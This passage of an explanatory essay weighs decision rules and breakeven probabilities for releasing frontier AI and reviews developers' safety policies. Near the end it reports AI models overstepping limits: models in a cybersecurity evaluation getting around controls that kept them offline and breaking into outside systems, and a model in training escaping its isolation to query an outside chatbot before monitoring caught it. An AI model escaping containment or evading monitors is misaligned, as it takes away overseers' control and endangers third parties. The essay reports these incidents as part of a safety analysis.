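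Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein answers that this objection depends on knowing something about the probabilities, because nobody can show that a person is overreacting to a small risk without some reason to think the risk is small. He concedes that the objection works when people know the risk is within a low range. If everyone agreed that the bad state had a probability between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, release would have an expected payoff above 99 and delay one of about 20, so a developer that still delayed would be giving up far too much for safety.

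Milton Friedman would have rejected decision rules that do without probabilities. He denied any valid distinction between risk and uncertainty, because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that we can treat his two Labradors the same way. Their reactions to cars and strangers imply probabilities, but this doesn't mean the dogs know anything about traffic. The reply seems right, if limited. An observer can always calculate the probability that a release decision implies, but that number is derived from the decision, so the developer still needs evidence about the model.

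### Catastrophes on every side

Maximin depends entirely on which worst cases people think of. Suppose someone points out that while the developer delays, a careless rival might release a more dangerous model, and that the developer's own model could have helped people defend themselves. If this lowers the worst outcome of delay to −1,500, maximin now favours restricted release. A critic of restricted release can then describe an even worse outcome for that option. Once extinction is conceivable under every option, all the worst outcomes are equal and the rule cannot rank the options, even if one makes extinction a thousand times more likely than another.

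Gardiner's defence is that only realistic threats should count. This is sensible, and people can often dismiss a far-fetched story without putting a number on it. But deciding what is realistic requires a judgment about probability. Under maximin, that judgment can determine the whole decision when a threat is borderline, because a threat is either counted in full or ignored.

Gardiner applied his principle to genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster argued for maximin in the case of nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. Strict rules on modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap and nutritious food, which would also be a catastrophe for them. Like Martin and Pindyck, he points out that a society can't afford to remove every potential catastrophe. One that tried might have nothing left to spend on serious hazards that were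 90 percent likely.

A worst-case rule also ignores extraordinary benefits. In *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, Rowell (2021) observed that a growing literature helps policymakers manage catastrophes, but that none existed on managing the chance of "miracles", such as a cure for cancer. If release had a payoff of 10,000 in the good state, a developer using alpha-maxmin would release unless *α* was above about 0.91. Including the best case doesn't solve the problem of invented scenarios, because a company can exaggerate a miracle as easily as a critic can exaggerate a disaster. Farber acknowledged that alpha-maxmin might encourage interest groups to exaggerate, but thought they probably had reasons to do so anyway.

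Sunstein still favors caution in the hardest cases. When the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, and he accepts that people may take too many precautions. That is easier to accept when the precautions cost only money, but it doesn't help when a precaution could itself cause the disaster.

### Testing a plan against many futures

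Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, which starts from a plan instead of a worst case. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds to hundreds of thousands of possible futures, each with different assumptions. They look for what the futures where the plan fails have in common, revise the plan to address that weakness, and run the model again. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, explained that the computation is meant to improve decisions, not predictions.

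A very small version can be done by hand. Suppose restricted release causes a loss of 200 in the bad state, instead of 1,000, because the developer's filters stop 80 percent of the harm. But the harm from an open release might be 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000, and the share that gets past the filters might be 5, 10, 20 or 40 percent, which makes 16 possible futures. If restricted release fails whenever its loss is more than 300, it fails in six of them.

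The developer might then add monitoring that halves whatever harm gets through. The revised plan fails in only three futures, all of which have at least 2,000 in harm from an open release and at least 20 percent of it getting past the filters. To prepare for these futures, the developer might plan to limit access to vetted customers if its tests show that people are getting past the filters too often.

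But the number of failures depends on which futures the analyst includes. Without the futures in which the harm is 4,000, the original plan fails in three out of 12. If the analyst adds a harm of 8,000, it fails in ten out of 20. Similar effects occur in real planning problems. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) compared several ways of sampling possible futures for a water system and found that the ranking of water users by robustness depended on the method. The sampled futures may also be too mild. *Excluded futures* (2020) criticised global environmental assessments for a "continuity bias", a tendency to focus on futures that develop gradually from current trends and play down sudden breaks.

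Defenders can reply that the method is meant to find the conditions under which a plan fails, not to count failures. Whichever futures the analyst samples, the original plan fails whenever the harm multiplied by the share that gets past the filters is more than 300. If the harm is 1,000, for example, the plan fails once more than 30 percent gets through. This is a good reply, and it makes robust decision making look more like an extension of breakeven analysis to several unknowns than a rival to it. The analyst finds the whole boundary between success and failure, then has to judge which side of it the world is on. The method can't find a boundary that involves something the model leaves out, so it is no better than the others at handling events nobody has imagined.

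### Waiting for information

If one option is irreversible and the developer can learn more before choosing, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Sunstein applied this idea to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), arguing that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

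In the table, delay is worth only 20 in the good state because the developer learns nothing from it. Suppose instead that a test during the delay would show which state the world is in. The developer could then release the model late in the good state, for a payoff of 80, or withhold it in the bad state and lose 10. Delay is now better than restricted release in both states, and better than immediate release if the probability of the bad state is above about 2 percent. Without the test, that threshold is about 7.5 percent.

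The benefit of waiting depends on how accurate the test is. If the test missed the bad state half the time, waiting would have an average payoff of −505 in that state, and restricted release would be better than waiting if the probability of the bad state was above about 6 percent. So to judge what waiting is worth, a developer needs a rough idea of both the probability of catastrophe and the accuracy of its tests. Sunstein makes a similar point about regulators. In principle they could calculate the costs and benefits of a delay, but the lack of information that makes them want to wait usually also makes this impossible.

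Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would have helped doctors find a treatment a year earlier, patients whom the treatment could have saved may die during the delay. A developer can sometimes learn more by releasing a model carefully than by keeping it in the laboratory, because if the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can watch how people try to misuse it.

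## How much catastrophic risk the benefits of AI could justify

A few researchers have calculated the breakeven probability of a catastrophe from AI. They mostly consider the risk that advanced AI as a whole, rather than the release of one model, would kill everyone. Their answers range from below 2 percent to above 97 percent, mostly because they make different assumptions about how good the future would be without a catastrophe.

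### Faster growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones set up the problem as a single gamble. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposed that adopting AI would raise growth in consumption from 2 to 10 percent a year, but with a one-time probability *p* of immediately killing everyone. Let *U*₀ be the value of the future without AI and *U*₁ its value with AI if people survive. Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*U*₁ is greater than *U*₀, so the breakeven probability is

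*p* = 1 − *U*₀ / *U*₁

This is the chemical plant's formula, *p* = *B*/*L*, with a benefit of *U*₁ − *U*₀ and a loss of *U*₁.

To compare the two futures, Jones needed a value for being alive. The figures that US agencies use imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. When *η*, the measure of risk aversion from the climate models, is 2, the value of a year of life in his formula is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average and being dead counts as zero. That value is 6 today, would be 6.9 at ten times today's consumption, and stays below 7 however much consumption grows.

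Jones discounts the future at 2 percent a year, half of which is the ordinary death rate. Adding up all future years at a growth rate *g* gives

*U* = 7 / 0.02 − 1 / (0.02 + *g*)

The value of the future is 325 at 2 percent growth and about 342 at 10 percent. Much faster growth makes the future only 5 percent better, so the breakeven probability of catastrophe is 4.9 percent. The table gives Jones's results for other assumptions.

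| Risk aversion, *η* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When *η* is 1 or less, the value of a year of life has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones found that unappealing, and economists mostly use higher values of *η*. With *η* at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only a few percent.

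Jones also uses a simpler model that assumes the risk instead of solving for it. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, and each year adds 10 percent growth and some chance of extinction. It should continue as long as a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth less than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At a risk of 1 percent that ratio is 10, and with *η* at 1 society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At 2 percent the ratio is 5, and a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption today, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones says he made up both percentages, and nobody could determine which is more accurate with the evidence available today.

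### If AI also lengthens life

Halving the death rate raises the breakeven probability from 4.9 to 29 percent when *η* is 2. People who are already rich soon gain little from extra consumption, but extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as in the same units, since both change people's chance of being alive.

Including a lower death rate also makes the result less sensitive to the value placed on a year of life. If that value is 12 times annual consumption instead of 6, the breakeven probability falls to 2.6 percent for growth alone, but only to 27 percent with the lower death rate. The result depends mainly on the medical assumption, and Jones assumes a large improvement, a doubling of life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

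The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes far more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI much more capable than people and supposes that it could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 1,400. Launching such a system immediately, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy if

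(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *p* below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the breakeven probability would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

The 97 percent figure is a poor guide to what people would accept because it counts 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. The figure also leaves out the option of launching later, which he adds in his next model. In that model, safety research reduces the risk during the wait, but about one person in 40 dies each year. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 19 percent, which takes eight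 months from a starting risk of 20 percent. If it removes half each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 3.4 percent, which takes 2.6 years from the same starting risk.

In more detailed versions, Bostrom often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers could learn fastest by studying the finished system. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful developers or to the military.

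Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the forum LessWrong expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that the paper's viewpoint, which counts only people now alive, may be one component of a more plausible view, but that he does not endorse it as the whole truth. The paper's high breakeven probabilities depend on a medical forecast that has no more evidence behind it than the catastrophe does.

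### Pricing everyone's life at once

All of Jones's figures start from the value of a statistical life, which OMB restricts to small risks. His own formula shows roughly where scaling it up goes wrong. With *η* at 2, the share *w* of consumption that someone would give up for life to avoid a probability *p* of dying now follows Weitzman's equation, with a *V* of 6:

*w* / (1 − *w*) = 6*p*

To avoid a 1 percent chance of death, this person would give up 5.7 percent of consumption. Multiplying the value of a year by the probability gives 6 percent. To avoid a 50 percent chance, the person would give up 75 percent, but multiplying gives an impossible 300 percent. The shortcut is therefore accurate enough for risks of around 1 percent but not for very large ones. Jones avoids the problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* by comparing whole futures instead of multiplying a dollar figure by the population.

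A second problem is that the breakeven probability for an average American does not apply to everyone. If AI raised everybody's growth equally and people had the same preferences, the breakeven probability would be 2.4 percent for someone who consumes twice the American average and 27 percent for someone who consumes a fifth of it. Jones notes that poorer people would be more willing to take the gamble, and Bostrom says the same of the old and the sick. All of them would face the same extinction risk, and no single probability is breakeven for everyone. The poor also may not get an equal share of the growth.

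People may also care about more than their own chance of dying. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, so a society that accepts a 4.9 percent risk of extinction for faster growth should also accept a 49 percent risk of a disaster that kills one person in ten. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than this implies. Extinction would also end families, cultures and every project meant to outlast the people working on it. If these losses make it worse than the model assumes, his breakeven probabilities are too high.

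### Paying to lower the risk

Jones later asked how much to spend on reducing the risk, assuming that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000, but the spending would protect decades of remaining life and could be spread over a decade or two.

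Spending to reduce AI risk is only worthwhile if it works. In the main case of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time, of which society can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. A linear approximation gives 40 percent of GDP because it ignores that each further increase in spending hurts more and reduces the risk by less.

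When one input is changed at a time, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk ranges from 5.9 percent of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5 percent, if society also values one future generation the size of today's population. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, notes that even 1 percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

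In the same model, with Jones's other inputs unchanged, spending anything at all is worthwhile if the ten-year risk is above a breakeven of about 0.24 percent. Someone who doubts that the risk is as high as 1 percent might still find it hard to be confident that it is below one in 400.

The weak point in Jones's analysis is how effectively spending reduces risk. He had to assume a value for this, and the best level of spending falls to zero if effectiveness is a fifth of his main figure. In the online discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a commenter asked how much risk reduction Jones had assumed per dollar and worried that $100 billion a year could make matters worse, since people in the field already accuse one another of doing so. Jones's model does not include the possibility that spending increases risk.

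A developer's scarcest resource may be computing power (compute) rather than money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that starts with 50 percent of its compute in research to make models more capable, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability that humans permanently lose control of it. The developer can take extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety work more time before each new level of capability, but it also delays better models and the point when research compute becomes available for other uses.

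Taking compute from customers gives up less than slowing capability research if customers can use more than 63.5 percent of all compute once the research is finished. Otherwise, the developer should slow capability research too. Gan also reports that at least 73 percent of the compute spending in one developer's 2026 accounts was not for serving paying customers. With that much in research, slowing research gives up less even if customers could use all the compute it frees.

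Gan limits the total loss to customers to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, then lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. These are the same result, because both roughly halve the accumulated hazard. Gan says the numbers are conditional on the scenario and are not estimates. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would cut the probability to 40 percent. The model therefore assumes that safety research works this well, and calculates only how much a given amount of it would lower the risk.

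Halving the hazard would not necessarily change the decision about whether to go ahead. If Jones's 29 percent is the right breakeven probability and losing control is as bad as extinction, extra safety work that lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent still leaves it too high, while a risk of 25 percent was acceptable without the work. The work changes the decision only if the initial risk is between 29 and about 50 percent. Outside that range it might still be well worth doing, but a developer could not use it to argue that an unacceptable system had become acceptable.

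### Adopting slowly while the danger is unknown

Society can adopt AI in some sectors before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that can each switch to a new technology that may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, so the least risky sectors should adopt first and the others should follow as confidence grows. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

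In their illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that the new technology is dangerous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average and half of the sectors that adopted it can't go back to the old one. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the first sector switches after about 18 years under their rule, and the last after about 43. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, the first switches after about 9 years, but the last after about 59. Faster progress can justify slower adoption in the riskiest sectors because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because delay sacrifices few benefits when future benefits are growing almost as fast as people discount them.

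The long waits partly reflect the assumption that the new technology is initially no better than the old one. More importantly, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gan cites a 2025 model by another economist, Gans, in which people learn by adopting the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. The case for starting with the least harmful uses is stronger than the case for any particular timetable, because those uses risk less harm even if people can learn only by using the technology.

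### Future people and slower disasters

Bostrom's models and the main case of Jones's spending model leave out people not yet born. *The A.I. Dilemma* counts them, though it discounts the future. A commenter in the discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objected that Jones does not address the true arguments against extinction and so "massively overvalues options that risk extinction." Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the breakeven probability. In Jones's calculations, it lowers the breakeven probability for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with *η* at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the breakeven probability rises from 30 to 91 percent, because many more people enjoy the longer lives.

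The same is true of Bostrom's arithmetic. Suppose we add a thousand future generations as large as today's, with lives of 80 years. If AI would lengthen only the lives of people now alive, the breakeven probability falls from 97 percent to 1.7 percent. If AI would also give everyone in those generations lives of 1,400 years, it falls only to 94 percent.

These comparisons are all between AI now and no AI ever. A ten-year delay could deprive many people alive today of their chance at a longer life, but someone born in 300 years would lose almost nothing, because they could still benefit from AI that arrived late. Future people therefore have a much stronger interest in a safer launch than in an early one. Bostrom leaves the analysis from their perspective to later work, but he cites his own 2003 finding that even very long delays can be best from that perspective if the delays reduce the risk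 of extinction.

The acceptable risk also depends on whether the catastrophe is modeled as one immediate event. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes cases in which extinction comes long after AI has taken over, for instance once the system gains a new ability. In Jones's formula, a continuing yearly risk has the same effect as a higher death rate. With *η* at 2, faster growth then justifies a risk of only about 0.1 percent a year, or 0.6 percent if AI also halves the ordinary death rate. A system could run for a year without trouble and still carry a yearly risk far above these levels.

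Growiec and Prettner find that society should pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and that it may be better not to develop such AI if some risk is unavoidable. The second finding fails only if the benefits from consumption are unlimited, and the first holds even then. The case for spending on safety therefore holds under most assumptions, provided that the spending works. Jones's conclusion that extra wealth alone justifies only a small risk for people who are already rich is similarly robust. The high breakeven probabilities are not, because they require both an enormous medical benefit and the assumption that waiting would forfeit it.

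### Releasing above breakeven

Competition could lead a developer to release a model even when its risk exceeds the breakeven probability the developer accepts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals who can each deploy a very powerful AI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe. If it isn't, both rivals suffer a loss *D*.

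Suppose the prize is $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost each firm $1 trillion. A firm without a rival breaks even when

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* = *I*

which gives a probability of 8.2 percent. Now suppose that a rival will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system if the firm holds back. The firm then faces the loss *pD* whatever it does, so the term cancels, and deploying first is better as long as (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *I*. That is true for any probability below 90 percent.

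Tan describes the same gap in terms of the prize. At a 10 percent risk, deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if the prize is above $122 billion, the "survival threshold." But fear of a rival will lead a firm to deploy for any prize above $11 billion. Tan calls the range between these two figures the "suicide region." A worse catastrophe widens this region because it raises the survival threshold but not the lower one.

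The result holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. If holding back might prevent the catastrophe, the calculation has to include part of the loss.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the firm holds back | Highest risk at which the firm deploys |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 100% | 90% |

Even a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back halves the risk that the firm will accept. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals cooperate when the harm is large enough, but argues that it describes the period before a race begins. Whether developers can still influence one another is an empirical question, but Tan assumes an answer when setting the payoffs.

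The incentive is even stronger for a firm that believes it is more careful than its rival. If it estimates its own risk at 10 percent and the rival's at 15 percent, deploying first reduces its expected loss by $50 billion, five times the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if there were no prize. Developers can't all be safer than one another, but Gilson quotes Jones describing how each one reasons: "maybe I'm safer than the other people."

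Tan proposes requiring the leader to post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. Fully correcting the incentive would take a deposit of twice the catastrophe's cost to one firm, here $2 trillion. Tan concedes that this is impossible in practice, though a smaller deposit would help. The alternative is for the winner to share the prize, giving up about 48 percent of it at a 10 percent risk. Someone would have to enforce that against a firm that, on Tan's assumptions, had just gained decisive power over its rival.

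## How frontier models are cleared for release and how their harms are estimated

Fines, deposits and shared prizes would all need a government to enforce them. In late 2026, developers still mostly decide whether a model is safe enough to release under their own published policies. In these policies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rely mainly on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. They do not ask for a breakeven probability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve developers' policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements.

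A developer could instead use a risk threshold, which limits the estimated probability of a harm of a given size. The breakeven probability *B*/*L* is one possible limit. Researchers have argued for risk thresholds since at least 2024, but developers have been slow to adopt them.

### The case for limits on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that AI companies had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in South Korea earlier that year to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define those thresholds by what a model can do.

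Regulators in other industries do set limits on risk. In US aviation, a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

The aviation limit is far stricter than breakeven. Suppose an airliner carries 150 people. At $10 million per statistical life, a crash costs $1.5 billion, so the limit of a one in a billion chance of a crash per flight hour is an expected loss of $1.50 an hour. If an hour of flight is worth $10,000 to the passengers and the airline, flying breaks even at a crash probability of about 1 in 150,000 per hour, more than 6,000 times the limit. Passengers don't have to accept that much risk, because engineers can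 make planes much safer at a cost well below the value of the flights. Breakeven is the most risk that the benefits could justify, and a developer that can get far below it at low cost should do so.

Koessler and colleagues thought risk thresholds would make it harder for a company to see an estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Thresholds also leave engineers free to choose their safeguards, whereas a rule that names particular safeguards may lock in poor ones. But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that has to stay under a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Whoever sets a threshold also has to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

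As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Suppose the risk threshold allows a release to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an engineered epidemic. If twenty people a year would try to cause one with the model's help, the model can raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000 without exceeding the threshold. The company then works out which test results would indicate an increase of that size.

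If two hundred people would try, the limit for each falls to 1 in 2 million, and the capability threshold should be lower. A capability threshold therefore still depends on an estimate of the risk, but the developer makes that estimate when setting the threshold instead of before every release. If the developer never writes the estimate down, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible.

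By 2025, developers had written down little about how they would manage risk. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many companies used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they point out that a company with no stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards.

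Breakeven analysis can sometimes recover that implicit tolerance. If a developer declines a $20 million safeguard against a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, it is acting as if the safeguard would lower the pandemic's probability by less than 1 in 500,000. Its staff may never have thought about the decision that way, and some might disagree with the number once they saw it.

These policies often leave out benefits too, perhaps partly because of the safety tradition they draw on. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations that treats risk as covering opportunities as well as losses, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product safety standard that defines risk only by the probability and severity of harm. They give priority to Guide 51 because it is meant for situations where lives are at stake. A developer that follows it can call a risk tolerable without stating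 what the model is worth, so there is no *B* to compare with the expected harm.

### Anthropic's weighing of benefits

Anthropic requires itself to consider benefits. Its first policy, published in 2023, matched safeguards to levels of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic does not commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

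The policy still has four capability thresholds. One covers models that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to make new ones. A third covers AI systems that could sabotage an organisation that relies heavily on them. The last covers automated research, and Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI was plausibly doubling the pace of AI progress.

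Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks. For each kind of threat, the company analyses the risk that remains after safeguards, then explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to the breakeven test. Saying that benefits justify a risk implies that the probability of harm is below *B*/*L*. Rough values for *B* and *L* would make that claim much easier to check, but the policy does not require them.

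If Anthropic defends a decision partly on the grounds of marginal risk when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

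The extra scrutiny is sensible because every developer can make this argument. If five developers have equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one, each can truthfully claim that its release adds no risk as long as the others release theirs, like the rivals in Tan's model. Anthropic makes a firmer promise for the opposite case, in which it has a model above the automated research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

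Capability thresholds are supposed to be easier to apply than risk thresholds, but they become harder to apply when a model is close to one. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for AI research. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

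### Which baseline to measure from

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels for misuse and for machine learning research. Google has also added lower levels for some significant risks. A model that reaches none of these levels counts as an acceptable risk. If a model reaches one for misuse, Google judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often similar harms have happened, and what other public models can already do.

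In its rules for accepting risk, Google explicitly compares benefits with risks only when deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, it can release the weights of a model that would otherwise need strong protection against theft. Google gives no method for making this comparison, although publishing weights is irreversible and so deserves the most careful analysis. It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

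Google considers what other models can do when it measures risk, so its baseline moves as those models change. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for one of its biological thresholds, which depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons also has a fixed baseline, a world with only the best models of 2023.

Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, 5 percent with the models already public, and 5.5 percent with a new one. The chance with the new model is 4.5 percentage points above the fixed 2021 baseline and half a point above the moving baseline of public models. The marginal risk of this release is half a point, so that is the right value of *p*. But if ten developers in turn each added half a point, the chance would rise from 5 to 10 percent, even though no single release looked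 important. A regulator might therefore want the marginal risk to judge each release and the increase from the fixed baseline to judge the industry.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI has two overlapping policies, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its own approach to severe risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. The *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels of capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones.

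During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, in response, the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

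The threshold led OpenAI to act without an estimate of how likely a serious cyberattack was. This is the main advantage of capability thresholds, since arguing over a probability could have taken longer than the pause. But OpenAI did not have to show that pausing for two weeks was better than pausing for one or ten. It mentions "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, but does not say how much the standards reduced the risk.

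Monitoring the models, one of the safeguards, reportedly uses computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of what the monitored work uses. If that work cost $1 billion a year, monitoring would cost $200 million a year and would break even by preventing one $1 billion incident every five years. The break-in at Hugging Face gives OpenAI's staff some basis for discussing whether that rate is plausible.

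In November, OpenAI described how it now clears a model in three stages, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research, it stays cut off from the internet because OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on good behaviour alone. Employees then use the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. The last stage is release to customers, before which OpenAI runs more safety tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

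A public release is therefore only one of several decisions that create risk. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has already accepted the risks of training it and using it internally. The *p* in a release calculation should include only the risk that public access adds, just as the TSA could ignore money it had already spent on scanners. A low *p* at release doesn't show that building the model was worthwhile, so the earlier stages need their own calculations.

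The report also describes a near miss on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, which would help only if someone gave the order quickly. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted biological laboratories to collect records like this one.

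### When tests find nothing wrong

Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and Google uses a safety case for models that reach a critical level. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted the idea in 1965.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the practice behind it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests only confirm this. AI developers usually write a safety case after building the model, and tend to argue that it is safe to deploy because they could not find a problem. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can become paperwork that approves a decision already made.

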